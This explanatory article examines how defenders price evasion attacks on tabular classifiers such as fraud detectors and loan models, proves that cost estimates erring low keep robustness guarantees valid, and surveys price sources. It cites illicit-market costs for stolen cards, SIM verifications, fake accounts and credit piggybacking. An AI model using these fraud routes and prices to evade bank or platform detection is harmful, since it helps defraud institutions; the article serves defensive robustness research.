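# Estimating an attacker's costs and gains when the attacker's capabilities are unknown

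## What does it mean to put a price on an attack?

A defender puts a price on an attack by estimating what it would cost the attacker and what the attacker would gain. Someone who attacks for money will usually leave a target alone if breaking it costs more than it pays, so a defender who knew both figures could tell which attacks to worry about. Defenders rarely know either figure, because they often cannot say who the attacker is, let alone what tools the attacker owns or what they paid for them.

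The problem is unusually clear in machine learning, where the target is a classifier, a program that learns from past examples how to sort new inputs into classes. Banks use classifiers to separate honest payments from fraudulent ones, and lenders use them to predict who will repay. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input so that the classifier gives it the label the attacker wants. For example, a fraudster can change details of a payment until the classifier lets it through. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, places evasion after a model has gone into use, unlike poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the data or the model during training.

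*Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022) explains what it means to put a price on an attack with a toy fraud detector that checks a payment's amount and the type of device that sent it. The detector flags a thief's $200 payment from an Android phone, and the thief alters the payment until it passes. In the paper's experiments on about 600,000 real transactions, the attacker can also change the email domain and the type of payment card. With those two fields added, the toy example can illustrate all the definitions.

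### The parts of the problem

A threat model describes who may attack, what they want, what they can do and what they know. Here, the attacker is a thief who wants to get a fraudulent payment past the detector. The thief can switch phones, open a new email account or get hold of another card. Kireev and colleagues assume "black-box" access: the attacker can submit any payment and read the detector's score, but cannot look inside the detector.

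Let x be the original payment and x′ an altered one. The feasible set, 𝓕(x), contains every x′ that the attacker can produce from x. It excludes payments with a negative amount. It also excludes payments with a different date of birth or account age if the bank holds those on file, since *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) lists both among the fields an attacker cannot change. The feasible set doesn't include the cost of each change, so a new email address and a new card are equally feasible even if the card costs the attacker more.

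The cost function, c(x, x′), is the amount an attacker must spend to turn x into x′, and it is zero when nothing changes. In the simplest version, each field has its own price, and the total cost is the sum of the prices of the changed fields. In their experiments, Kireev and colleagues priced changing the device at $0.10, the email domain at $0.20 and the card type at $20, so a thief who changes all three spends $20.30. The budget, ε, is the most an attacker will spend on one attack.

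On the other side of the ledger is the gain, g, which is what a successful attack is worth to the attacker, in the same units as cost. For the detector it is the amount of the payment. Utility is gain minus cost:

u(x′) = g(x′) − c(x, x′)

The margin, τ, is the smallest utility for which the attacker will attack. Suppose a thief has a margin of $50 and needs a new card and a new device to get past the detector. The utility is $179.90 on a $200 payment, so the thief goes ahead, but only $39.90 on a $60 payment, so the thief does not attack.

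### Why distance does not do the job

Most research on evasion measures how far the altered input x′ lies from the original x, and doesn't put a price on the attack. Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, a review of 53 papers, give the usual definition of an evasion attack, in which the classifier gets x′ wrong and ‖x′ − x‖ₚ stays below a small constant. The double bars stand for a distance, and p selects which one. L₀ counts the fields that changed, L₂ is ordinary straight-line distance, and L∞ is the largest change in any single field.

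Measuring an attack by distance makes sense for pictures. Every number in an image gives the brightness or color of a pixel on the same scale, and shifting all of them slightly leaves the picture looking the same. A small distance therefore stands in both for a change that a person would not notice and for one that leaves a picture of a cat still a picture of a cat.

Distance is harder to define for a bank's table of payments. It is unclear whether a change from $200 to $201 is noticeable, and even its size depends on the units, since it is 1 in dollars and 100 in cents. The device field is worse, because Android and iPhone can't be subtracted from each other. Programmers get round this with one-hot encoding, which gives each category its own column and puts a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the others. With three device types, a switch might turn [0,1,0] into [1,0,0]. *Crafting Imperceptible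 On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (He, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) points out that every such switch produces the same large L₂ distance (it works out at √2, about 1.41), while a numerical change that fools the model equally well can be far smaller.

That fixed distance comes from the encoding and carries no information about the attacker. AURORA, an open-source testing tool that Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) present in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, counts any valid swap of category as a distance of 2. It therefore treats a new device and a new card as changes of the same size, though on the prices above one costs 200 times as much as the other. A tight limit on distance can also exclude cheap changes. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* limits the attacker to an L∞ distance of 0.05 to keep the altered records financially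 plausible. If a table stores the device in one-hot form, switching phones changes two columns by 1.0 each, which is twenty times the limit. A test under that limit would never try the switch, even though it costs the thief only ten cents.

Unlike a distance, a cost can also depend on the direction of the change. Raising a figure on a loan application may be expensive and lowering it free. Costs also add up across changes, whereas L∞ measures only the largest change, so altering one field and altering twenty can give the same L∞ distance.

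Even if somebody found a sensible way to measure the distance between two payments, it might be irrelevant. A jump from $200 to $2,000 is obvious, but if the detector passes the larger payment, the thief gets ten times as much. Researchers working on images normally require that the altered input keep its true meaning. Kireev and colleagues drop that requirement for tables. They count an altered input as a threat if it is feasible, fits the attacker's budget and achieves the attacker's goal, however much it differs from the original.

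*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) mentions weighing costs and benefits but keeps L₂ distance as the "most established" choice, partly because people check some decisions by hand and may notice a record that looks odd. It adds that nobody had tested the alternative measures against human judgment. The point about human checks is fair, but they seem to fit better as a risk that lowers the attacker's expected gain than as a geometric limit on the input.

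A more practical objection to pricing attacks in money is the labor involved. In *CaFA*, Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025) compare nine earlier attacks on tabular models and find one, by Kireev and colleagues, that measures cost in money. Somebody has to set those prices by hand for each field, and prices for a fraud detector are no use for a phishing filter. Ben-Tov and colleagues prefer a measure that software can compute from any table, combining the number of changed fields with the size of the changes. This helps anyone testing many models, but it can't show in dollars whether the attack pays.

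### Two kinds of attacker

Kireev and colleagues describe two attackers who reason in costs. Let F(x′) be the label that the classifier gives to x′, and y the correct label of the original. The cost-bounded attacker makes any attack that costs no more than a fixed budget:

maximize 1[F(x′) ≠ y] over x′ in 𝓕(x), subject to c(x, x′) ≤ ε

The symbol 1[…] equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 when it is false. The maximum is 1 if at least one change within the attacker's budget fools the classifier, and 0 if none does. The attacker accepts any such change, not just the cheapest. Because this yes-or-no target is awkward to compute with, Kireev and colleagues replace it with the classifier's loss, a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from the correct label. The resulting problem has the same form as the standard one for images, except that it measures a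 change by its price instead of by distance.

A fixed budget has an odd consequence. The attacker will spend $20 on a card to push through a $15 payment, and will refuse to spend $100 on a payment of $2,000. The utility-bounded attacker, who makes any attack whose utility reaches the margin, does neither:

maximize 1[F(x′) ≠ y] over x′ in 𝓕(x), subject to g(x′) − c(x, x′) ≥ τ

The two problems are closer than they look. Assume that the gain is fixed for each starting input, so that no change the attacker makes alters what the payment is worth: g(x′) = g(x). Then the condition g(x) − c(x, x′) ≥ τ rearranges to

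c(x, x′) ≤ g(x) − τ

which is the cost-bounded condition again, with a separate budget ε(x) = g(x) − τ for each input. Any method that can handle a budget can handle this attacker too, once it has a different budget for each row of the table. With a fixed budget of $30 and a margin of $10, three payments compare as follows.

| Payment | Most a cost-bounded attacker will spend | Most a utility-bounded attacker will spend |
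|---|---|---|
| $15 | $30 | $5 |
| $200 | $30 | $190 |
| $2,000 | $30 | $1,990 |

Whether a defense assumes attackers with a fixed budget or utility-bounded attackers affects how well it works. Kireev and colleagues trained models to resist one kind of attacker and then attacked them with the other. On a set of 300,000 home-loan applications, where the gain is the size of the loan, training against a fixed budget gave little protection from utility-bounded attackers, and at one setting it raised the attackers' profit. The same training did help on the payments data. On both datasets, models trained against utility-bounded attackers resisted both kinds of attacker better than undefended models did.

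The assumption of fixed gain is a strong one for a fraud detector, because the amount is among the things a thief can change. *Adversarial classification* (2018) describes fraudsters who learn that one huge transaction attracts attention and switch to frequent smaller ones. When the gain can move, the budget g(x) − τ no longer captures the attacker's condition. A little algebra repairs it, by counting any gain given up as a cost:

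c(x, x′) + [g(x) − g(x′)] ≤ g(x) − τ

A thief who trims a $200 payment to $150 has in effect paid $50 for the change. Kireev and colleagues tested the assumption of a fixed gain by letting the attacker raise the amount at a cost of one dollar for each dollar added. Attacks on undefended models had much the same results as before, which is perhaps unsurprising, since the extra gain and cost cancel. Training against utility-bounded attackers still helped, but stricter training no longer reliably gave better protection. The researchers attribute this to the training having assumed a fixed gain.

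### Costs came first

Kireev and colleagues present their work as a return to an older approach. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues treated spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary. Changing a message from x to x′ costs the adversary W(x, x′), the sum of the costs of the individual changes. The adversary finds the cheapest set of changes that gets the message past the filter, and makes them only if they cost less than the utility gained by fooling the filter. This adversary is a utility-bounded attacker with a margin of about zero. Since the gain is the same for every message, it is also a cost-bounded attacker with a single budget.

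A year later, Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, objected that real attackers do not have perfect knowledge of the classifier, and asked how much they could learn by sending it test messages. They defined the minimal adversarial cost as the lowest cost of any input that the classifier labels harmless. (A cost-bounded attacker who can find that input succeeds exactly when the input's cost is within budget.) They also counted lost reward as a cost. In their example, a card fraudster who skips certain purchases may be less likely to be detected but gains less.

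The cost function that Lowd and Meek studied most closely is a weighted sum of the changes to each feature, measured from the input the attacker would ideally use. For a spammer, that input is the email with the best sales pitch, and deleting the product's name from it has a higher cost than deleting most other words. This function is formally a distance, so cost and distance are less sharply separated than the later dispute suggests. It is also a cost because its weights reflect how much each change hurts the attacker, which an unweighted distance leaves out.

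Researchers then discovered that tiny changes to an image's pixels could fool classifiers, and attention shifted to images. Kireev and colleagues write that the field then "largely abandoned" costs in favor of mathematical distances. Researchers carried this habit over to tabular data. Of the 19 gradient-based attacks on tabular models that Dyrmishi and colleagues review, 13 are adapted from methods for images.

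### Who knows the figures

Putting costs back into the problem means that someone has to estimate them, a difficulty the early papers mostly set aside. Dalvi and colleagues assumed that each player knows all of the other's costs and utilities. They admitted that this is unlikely in practice, but thought it plausible that each side could make a rough guess. Using distance instead still involves guessing, because someone has to decide how large a change to allow, which also requires knowledge of the domain.

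An attacker knows more about the costs and gains of an attack than the defender does. A thief who has bought a card knows what it cost, and knows what a stolen $200 is worth after the effort of getting it. Kireev and colleagues expect attackers to have these figures "by practical necessity". The bank can see the amount of each payment, which helps it estimate the gain, but it has to infer the prices the thief pays, the margin and even which changes the thief can make. Kireev and colleagues argue that the bank can do without the exact cost if it has a lower bound, a figure that the attacker's true cost cannot fall below.

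## Why is a cost estimate that is too low still safe?

A defender who underestimates an attacker's costs prepares for a stronger attacker than the real one. The defense must withstand every attack the real attacker can afford, plus some that attacker can't. Kireev and colleagues therefore ask only for a lower bound on costs, because a system that is robust under that bound is robust against any attacker "whose costs are at least as high as estimated". They give no proof, but a short one exists, and it shows which other mistakes are harmless and which are dangerous.

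### The proof

The thief with the flagged $200 payment would pay $0.10 to change the device, $0.20 to change the email domain and $20 to change the card. Suppose the thief has a budget of $18, and the bank doesn't know what a stolen card costs and estimates $15. There are seven possible combinations of changes to the three fields.

| Fields changed | True cost | Estimated cost | Within an $18 budget? |
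|---|---|---|---|
| Device | $0.10 | $0.10 | Yes |
| Email | $0.20 | $0.20 | Yes |
| Device and email | $0.30 | $0.30 | Yes |
| Card | $20.00 | $15.00 | Only at estimated prices |
| Card and device | $20.10 | $15.10 | Only at estimated prices |
| Card and email | $20.20 | $15.20 | Only at estimated prices |
| All three | $20.30 | $15.30 | Only at estimated prices |

The thief can afford only three of these combinations, but the bank believes the thief can afford all seven. If the detector still flags the payment after each of the seven, it also flags it after each of the three. The bank's conclusion that this thief can't get through is therefore still right, even though its cost estimate for the card is too low.

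The general argument is similar. It assumes that the estimated cost ĉ(x, x′) is at most the true cost c(x, x′) for every x′ in the feasible set 𝓕(x).

1. Take any altered input x′ that the attacker can afford, so that c(x, x′) ≤ ε.
2. The estimate is no higher than the true cost, so ĉ(x, x′) ≤ ε as well. The defender therefore also counts x′ as affordable.
3. This works for every x′ the attacker can afford, so the defender's set contains the attacker's set: {x′ : c(x, x′) ≤ ε} ⊆ {x′ : ĉ(x, x′) ≤ ε}.
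4. If the classifier gives the correct label to everything in the larger set, it gives the correct label to everything in the smaller one.

A low estimate can still cause a false alarm, but it can't cause false assurance, which is a verdict of "secure" on a system that is worth attacking. If the detector lets the payment through once the thief changes the card, the bank will wrongly conclude that a thief with $18 can beat the detector, when the card really costs $20.

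Whether the error matters depends on the thief's budget. A thief with $10 can't buy the card at either price, and a thief with $25 can buy it at both. The bank's set and the thief's set differ only for budgets of at least $15 but less than $20.30. Outside that range, the bank would gain nothing by learning the true price.

The estimate has to be low for each attack, not just for changing every field at once. Suppose the bank prices the email change at $5 and the card at $15. Changing all three fields then comes to $20.10, which is below the true $20.30. But a thief with one dollar can afford a new email address, and the bank has assumed the thief can't. The simplest way to avoid this error is to price each field at or below its true cost. If costs add up across fields, the estimate for every combination will then also be at or below its true cost.

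### The cheapest attack

We can write the same result as m̂ ≤ m, where m is the true cost of the cheapest successful attack and m̂ is the lowest of the defender's cost estimates across all successful attacks.

This holds even if wrong prices lead the defender to pick the wrong attack as the cheapest. Suppose the detector passes the $200 payment after either of two alterations. In the first, the thief uses a new card and a new device, which actually costs $20.10 but which the bank estimates at $15.10. In the second, the thief changes the device and trims the payment by $18. If the bank counts the lost $18 as a cost, this attack costs $18.10, and the bank estimates it correctly. The bank therefore takes the first attack to be the cheapest, at $15.10, when the second is actually the cheapest, at $18.10. Its estimate of the lowest cost is still below the true one.

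To see why, let x\* be the attack that is cheapest at true prices. It is also on the defender's list, at an estimated price no higher than its true price, and the lowest figure on a list can't be higher than any entry:

m̂ ≤ ĉ(x, x\*) ≤ c(x, x\*) = m

So the bank can safely say that nobody will get this payment through for less than $15.10. It would be less wise to use the same estimate to decide what to fix, because it can be a poor guide to where the weak point is. If the bank spent its money on making cards harder to swap, the thief would still have the $18.10 attack, and the true cost of beating the detector would not change.

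### Gains, budgets and margins

A utility-bounded attacker weighs the cost against a gain and a margin, and the defender has to estimate those too. The proof carries over if each error makes the attack look more attractive. Let the estimated gain ĝ be at least the true gain, the estimated cost ĉ at most the true cost, and the estimated margin τ̂ at most the true margin. For any attack that is really worth making,

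ĝ(x′) − ĉ(x, x′) ≥ g(x′) − c(x, x′) ≥ τ ≥ τ̂

so the defender also counts it as worth making. The larger set again contains the smaller one. This version doesn't need the assumption that the gain is fixed. If the gain is fixed, a high estimate of the gain or a low estimate of the margin simply enlarges the budget g(x) − τ.

Suppose a thief needs a new card and a new device to get a $68 payment through, and wants at least $50 in profit. The true utility is $47.90, so the thief doesn't attack. If the bank underestimates the card's cost at $15, it calculates a utility of $52.90 and prepares for an attack that won't happen.

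Lenin (2015), in *Reliable and Efficient Determination of the Likelihood of Rational Attacks*, reaches a similar result for attack trees, which are diagrams that break an attack into steps. If the prize P is fixed and E is the least that an attacker can expect to spend on winning it, the attacker's best possible utility is

U = max{0, P − E}

where the zero stands for not attacking. A lower bound on E therefore gives an upper bound on U. If even the lower bound on expenses is as large as the prize, the attack can't pay.

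The table gives the safe direction for each quantity, with an example of what goes wrong in the other direction.

| Quantity | Safe error | How the opposite error misleads the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Cost, c | Too low | It prices a card at $25, and a thief with $22 buys one for $20. |
| Gain, g | Too high | It thinks the stolen goods will sell for $15. They sell for $40, so spending $20.10 to get them pays. |
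| Budget, ε | Too high | It assumes that thieves will spend $10. One spends $20 on a card. |
| Margin, τ | Too low | It assumes that nobody bothers for less than $50. A thief spends $20.10 to steal $60 and is happy with $39.90. |
| Feasible set, 𝓕(x) | Too large | It assumes that nobody can change an account's age. A thief buys an old account. |

Even if a bank gets all five quantities wrong in the safe direction, its verdict is still valid, though it may be very pessimistic. It is also safe to underestimate the attacker's risk of being caught, because that risk makes attacking less attractive.

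The last row of the table is an extreme case of the first. Leaving a change out of the feasible set has the same effect as giving it an infinite cost, which is the largest possible overestimate. Software can leave changes out by accident. Kireev and colleagues search for attacks by letting numerical fields take only the values on a grid, and they point out that a coarser grid makes the search faster but can miss cheaper attacks that lie between the grid points.

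The safest margin is zero if the attacker only wants money, because such an attacker will not knowingly make a loss, but someone who attacks for fame might. The defender can account for this by adding a dollar value for the fame to the gain, but has to guess that value, and a guess that is too low is unsafe. Lenin studies only attackers who seek profit.

The safest assumption about the attacker's budget is that it has no limit. This doesn't make every system worth attacking, since an attacker with unlimited money still has no reason to spend $100 on a $50 prize. Lenin studied what an analyst gains by assuming a limit on the attacker's total spending. When the attack is a single step that the attacker can retry after each failure, the limit changes the verdict only if the attacker can't pay for even one attempt. When the attacker has to complete two steps, a limit can sometimes change the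 verdict from "insecure" to "secure", but only if the analyst knows the prize's value very precisely, in some cases to within less than a euro. Lenin doubts that anyone can estimate a prize that precisely, and considers the model with unlimited money more reliable.

### Trading costs against the budget

Halving every cost has the same effect as doubling the budget:

½ c(x, x′) ≤ ε exactly when c(x, x′) ≤ 2ε

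If the bank halves its prices, it lists a $20 card at $10 and assumes that a thief with $15 can afford it. This has the same effect as listing the card at $20 and assuming the thief has $30. A bank that halves the true prices therefore also protects itself against thieves with twice the budget it assumed. Conversely, assuming half the real budget does the same damage as doubling every price.

This lets the defender measure how cautious a low estimate is. Suppose the defender knows that each estimate lies between c/k and c, where c is the attack's true cost. Then the attacks that look affordable on a budget of ε include every attack that is really affordable on ε, and none that costs more than kε. In the card example, k is 4/3, so a bank that plans for thieves with $18 never plans for an attack that a thief with $24 couldn't afford.

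A utility-bounded attacker will spend up to the gain minus the margin, so with a $200 payment and a margin of $50, the thief will spend up to $150. Halving all the prices is equivalent to doubling that limit to $300. Doubling the gain instead would raise the limit to $350, so it is a slightly more cautious assumption.

### Why good estimates still matter

After arguing that a lower bound is enough, Kireev and colleagues appear to take it back. In reporting their experiments, they write that an effective defense needs "an adequate estimation of the adversary's capabilities". In their conclusion, they say the main limitation of their work is that the defender has to estimate the attacker's costs, budget and valuation of success, and they call for more research on what happens when these estimates are wrong. If a lower bound is enough, it isn't obvious why these estimates should be a problem.

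They support the need for an adequate estimate with a case in which the defender trains a model against attackers with a budget of 10, but the real attacker has 1,000 and makes a high profit. Since only the ratio of cost to budget matters, assuming a hundredth of the real budget is equivalent to overestimating the cost of every change by a factor of 100. This violates the condition that the estimated cost must not exceed the true cost. The experiment therefore doesn't contradict the claim that a low cost estimate is safe, though underestimating the attacker's budget or gain is unsafe.

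The experiments can look worse than the theory for a second reason. The claim about lower bounds applies to a system that is already robust at the estimated costs, whereas the experiments train a model on attacks to make it robust, which doesn't always work. On the home-loan data, for instance, models trained for margins below $500,000 did not completely stop attackers who wanted larger profits. An attacker who insists on more profit has fewer attacks to choose from, so a model that withstood the smaller margin would also have withstood the larger one. These models were therefore not fully robust even at the margins they were trained for, and better cost estimates would not have fixed that.

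A guarantee needs only a bound on the safe side for each item on the list of things the defender has to estimate. The list is still a fair description of what a useful defense needs, because excessive caution has drawbacks too.

### The price of a low estimate

Zero is the lowest possible cost estimate, and it is always valid. If every change is free, the attacker can make any change in the feasible set, and the obvious defense is to ignore all the fields that an attacker can change. Kireev and colleagues built models like this for comparison by replacing those fields with zeros. Attackers of the kind they assumed cannot affect the output of such a model.

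How much accuracy the defender loses depends heavily on the data. On a set of about 3,400 Twitter accounts, where the task is to tell bots from people, ignoring the fields lowered accuracy from 77.5% to 77.3%, so a defender there has little reason to estimate costs. Accuracy fell from 75.5% to 68.5% on the payments data, and from 68% to 55.6% on the home loans, where random guessing gets about 50%. A lender who assumes that every change is free will end up with a model of little use, and would benefit greatly from a higher lower bound on costs.

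Assuming that attackers have a large budget can cancel out the benefit of good prices. When the researchers trained a model on the payments data to resist attackers with $30, its accuracy dropped to 66%, which is worse than ignoring the three fields. Changing all three fields costs only $20.30, so the prices no longer rule out any changes to them once the budget exceeds that amount.

Lenin calls this excess over-securing and accepts some of it to make the calculations easier. Earlier attack-tree models that tried to copy the limits of real attackers took so long to compute that analysts could hardly use them. Giving the attacker impossible powers, such as the ability to retry a failed step forever, made the calculations much simpler. Lenin admits that nobody had studied how much extra spending this approach causes.

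Kireev and colleagues make the same trade-off when they train their models. Finding one attack at exact prices can take seconds, and training needs thousands of them, so they replace the true cost with a simpler one that never exceeds it. Under the simpler cost, every switch in a categorical field, such as the card type, has the price of the cheapest one available. Partial switches are also allowed at a partial price, so the imaginary attacker could pay half the price to make a phone half Android and half iPhone. Although this allows attacks that are impossible in practice, it still includes every attack a real thief can afford.

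### The engineer's load

Lenin compares the method to civil engineering. Engineers could try to calculate the exact stress at which a building will break by solving equations with thousands of variables. In practice, Lenin writes, they instead calculate a stress at which the building will definitely hold. That figure is a lower bound on the building's strength, just as the defender's estimate is a lower bound on what it takes to break the system.

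For materials that bend before they break, such as steel, engineers can show that a frame will hold by finding one way for the forces to pass through it that balances the load without overstressing any part. The frame will hold even if the real forces take a different path. In the same way, the bank's $15.10 was a valid lower bound even though it came from the wrong attack. Engineers can also find an upper bound on the frame's strength by calculating the load at which it would collapse in one particular way. For the bank, one successful attack at $18.10 proves that the cheapest attack costs at most that much. Failed attacks don't prove anything about the minimum, since the tester may have missed a cheaper attack that works.

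A best guess offers less protection than either kind of bound. The bank's most accurate estimate of the card's price is likely to be too high about as often as it is too low, and each time it is too high, the bank risks false assurance. Lenin makes this point about methods that try to calculate the attacker's exact profit. They can overestimate or underestimate it, while an upper bound can only overestimate it.

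That is true of the calculation, but its result is only as reliable as the figures that go into it. If the bank prices the card at $25, then $25.10 for a card and a device is not a lower bound, however carefully the bank does the rest. Lenin's thesis does not cover how to obtain these figures.

A robustness guarantee, which is a proof that no attack within stated limits succeeds, is therefore always conditional. The estimated costs must be no higher than the attacker's true costs, and the budget, or the gain and the margin, must also be conservative. The feasible set must include everything the attacker can do. The classifier must also label every input in the resulting set correctly, which is a stronger requirement than withstanding the attacks that someone has tried. The guarantee doesn't cover attackers for whom these conditions don't hold. For example, a thief who already has many stolen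 cards may be able to use one for much less than $15, so the bank's proof doesn't apply to that thief.

Lenin acknowledges that nobody can measure the security of a real organization directly. An analyst can only show that a model of the organization is secure, then wait to see whether events prove the model wrong. When an attack succeeds, the model was wrong if it didn't include the attack, and the method of calculation was wrong if the model included the attack but the analysis had ruled it out. Engineers can load a steel beam in a laboratory until it fails, but a bank can't test thieves that way, so it needs some other evidence that a stolen card costs at least $15.

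## Where do figures for an attacker's costs come from?

Figures for an attacker's costs mostly come from researchers' assumptions, experts' rankings, prices on underground markets, and rewards that companies offer to anyone who can break their products. Few of these figures are lower bounds on their own. If a bank sees a stolen card on sale for $20, it learns that a thief can get one for $20 or less, which is an upper bound. To treat $20 as a lower bound too, the bank needs a reason to think that no thief can get one for less.

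### Prices that researchers assumed

Kireev and colleagues priced each change by imagining how an attacker would make it. Of the three card-fraud prices, changing the device has the lowest, at $0.10, because software can do it with little effort. Changing the email domain is priced at $0.20 because attackers usually have to register a new address by hand. Only the $20 for a card comes from a market, and it was roughly the going rate on US darknet marketplaces (hidden websites that sell illegal goods).

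For the home-loan applications, the researchers sorted the fields into six groups.

| What the applicant changes | Example | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Details that take almost no effort | Applying on a different weekday | $0.10 |
| Income | Showing a higher income | $1 for each extra dollar |
| Phone number | Buying a SIM card | $10 |
| Documents that can change for a while | Putting a car in the applicant's name, then giving it back | $100 |
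| Forged documents or permanent changes | Buying a fake diploma | $1,000 |
| Credit score from an outside agency | Borrowing a stranger's good credit | $10,000 per operation |

Only the SIM card's cost is based on a darknet price. Kireev and colleagues chose the $1,000 and $10,000 figures "for the sake of an example". These figures are good enough for testing an algorithm, but a lender couldn't use them to show that fraud is unprofitable.

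The table's cost for raising income looks especially doubtful. If a forged payslip costs about as much as a fake diploma, an applicant can add $50,000 to their apparent income for about $1,000. The table puts the cost of that change at $50,000, which would be 50 times too high.

The credit-score price comes from a small model of "credit piggybacking", in which someone with poor credit pays to become an authorized user on a stranger's account. Scores run from 0 to 1. The model assumes that the stranger has a perfect score of 1, and that each operation moves the applicant's score x to the average of the two:

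x′ = (x + 1)/2

The applicant's distance from a perfect score was 1 − x and is now 1 − x′ = (1 − x)/2, so each operation halves it. After n operations,

1 − x′ = (1 − x)/2ⁿ

and solving for n gives the number of operations needed to get from x to x′:

n = log₂((1 − x)/(1 − x′))

To go from 0.5 to 0.75, the applicant has to halve the gap from 0.5 to 0.25, which takes log₂ 2 = 1 operation and costs $10,000. Going from 0.9 to 0.95 costs the same, although the score rises by only a fifth as much. Going from 0.5 to 0.95 takes about 3.32 operations, or $33,200. A real applicant can't buy part of an operation, so they would have to pay for four, at $40,000. The formula therefore errs on the safe side by underestimating the cost. It also underestimates the cost by assuming a perfect donor, because averaging with a weaker score would help the applicant less.

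The figure of $10,000 per operation is harder to defend. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, took action against a Denver company that charged customers between $325 and $4,000, and sometimes more, for piggybacking. If a $325 purchase worked as the model assumes, the table's figure would be about 31 times the real price. The FTC alleged that the company couldn't support its claims about higher scores, so many customers may have got much less than the model assumes, but a lender can't count on every such service being useless.

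A field with no price is a bigger problem, because it then counts as infinitely expensive to change. In the card-fraud data, Kireev and colleagues priced only the fields for which they could describe a method and estimate its cost. In the loan data, attackers can change 28 of the 33 fields. Anyone building a similar table for a real system should start with every price at zero and raise a price only when there is evidence for it.

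### Ranking changes instead of pricing them

Experts often know which of two changes is harder without knowing what either costs. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses such knowledge to sort changes into negligible, low, medium and high cost, with separate ratings for raising and lowering a feature.

The main example is a classifier that detects spam links on Twitter. These links often send the user through a chain of other addresses before the harmful page. The ratings for four of the features show how much the direction matters.

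| Feature | Cost of lowering it | Cost of raising it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of IP addresses in the chain | Low | Negligible |
| Geographical distance the chain covers | High | Negligible |
| Average number of IP addresses per landing page | Low | High |
| Number of tweets from the account | Negligible | Medium |

Experts should consider more than money when they assign these ratings. A change may stop the attack from working. For example, a website that secretly mines cryptocurrency on visitors' computers can't easily remove the mining code that a detector looks for. Other changes attract attention, such as sending more tweets than 99% of users. Experts should also consider what the attacker starts with, because disguising something malicious may cost more or less than altering something harmless.

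Chen and colleagues then turn each rating into a permitted range. An attacker can change a feature's value from x to any value between x − l and x + h, where l and h are larger for changes with lower cost ratings. They set l and h as percentages of the feature's largest value. If the largest value were 10,000 tweets and the percentage for medium-cost changes were 10%, a spammer could add up to 1,000 tweets.

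These ranges don't give a total cost, because the attacker can change every feature by its full allowance at once. To test their models, the researchers therefore define a total cost in which a unit of change counts for more when the feature's range is narrower. If a low-cost feature can change twice as much as a medium-cost one, changing it by one unit costs half as much.

Neither the ranges nor the totals are in dollars, and Chen and colleagues describe the categories as relative. They tune the widths of the ranges to balance accuracy and robustness. This is a reasonable way to build a classifier, but the resulting widths aren't evidence of what spammers pay.

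A ranking is more useful with at least one reliable price. Chen and colleagues note that a new domain name generally costs an attacker less than renting and maintaining a server. If that is always true and a domain name costs at least $1, a server also costs at least $1. More generally, a defender can use the lower bound for the cheapest change in a category as the lower bound for every change in it, and price negligible changes at zero. These estimates are crude, but they will be too high only if the ranking or the original price is wrong.

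### What fake accounts cost

Researchers have unusually good price data for fake social media accounts. Most platforms text a code to a phone number before they let someone open an account, and vendors with thousands of SIM cards sell access to these codes. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a study in *Science*, introduced an index of these vendors' daily prices that covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms.

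The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for verifying a fake account in the year to July 2025. The price was $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the US, $0.10 in the UK and $0.08 in Russia. Across all countries, the average was $0.10 for X and Instagram and $1.02 for WhatsApp.

An average price can be far above what a careful attacker pays. According to its *Methodology*, the Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index gives more weight to prices at which more verifications are for sale. Suppose one vendor has 10,000 at $0.20 each and another has 1,000 at $0.05. The weighted average is about $0.19, but an attacker who needs 500 can buy them all for $0.05 each. The index also covers only a few of the 17 vendors the researchers identified, so a cheaper one may be missing.

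Attackers can also choose which country's accounts to buy. Most readers won't notice that a Facebook account posting about a US election was registered in Russia, so the high price of Japanese accounts doesn't protect Japanese Facebook users. It gives more protection on WhatsApp, where other users can see the phone number's country code. The relevant price is therefore that of the cheapest account that would serve the attacker's purpose.

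Sometimes a different product is cheaper. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, a NATO StratCom Centre report (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026), found that in late 2025 ready-made fake accounts cost an average of 0.8 euro cents on Instagram and 1.3 cents on X. A defender who used the index's average price for a verification alone, $0.10, as a lower bound on the cost of a fake Instagram account would therefore overestimate that cost by a factor of about ten.

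An attacker may not need to own an account. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues paid €121 for 17,442 fake comments on their own advertisements, or about 0.7 cents each, and the vendors supplied the accounts.

Prices for likes can also be used to check the $0.025 that Kireev and colleagues charged for changing the number of likes per tweet in their Twitter data. The Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index quotes an earlier NATO finding that €10 could buy 10,000 likes, or a tenth of a cent each. If likes on Twitter cost the same, adding one like to every tweet would cost about one cent for an account with ten tweets and about a dollar for one with a thousand. The $0.025 price would then be a valid lower bound for the large account but not for the small one, so whether a single price for a feature is a valid lower bound can depend on the starting input.

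Failed attempts can raise an attacker's costs. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, only 21% of attempts worked with one large provider, compared with over 90% with another. If both charged $0.26 per attempt, whether or not it succeeded, an account would cost about $1.24 on average from the first and $0.29 from the second. A buyer could still succeed on the first attempt and pay only $0.26, so a defender who wants a lower bound on what any particular attacker spends should use the price of one attempt.

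Demand can also raise prices. In the 30 days before national elections, the price of an account rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp. A defender who measured prices during the campaign would overestimate the costs of an attacker who bought accounts earlier.

### Who pays less than the market price?

Market prices can overstate an attacker's costs, because some attackers don't need to buy. Vendors who run their own SIM farms pay for the cards and equipment, and their prices normally have to cover those costs plus a profit, so the retail price overstates their costs if they attack a platform directly. Competition can push prices down toward the cost of supplying one more unit, but the most efficient vendors may still pay less than that.

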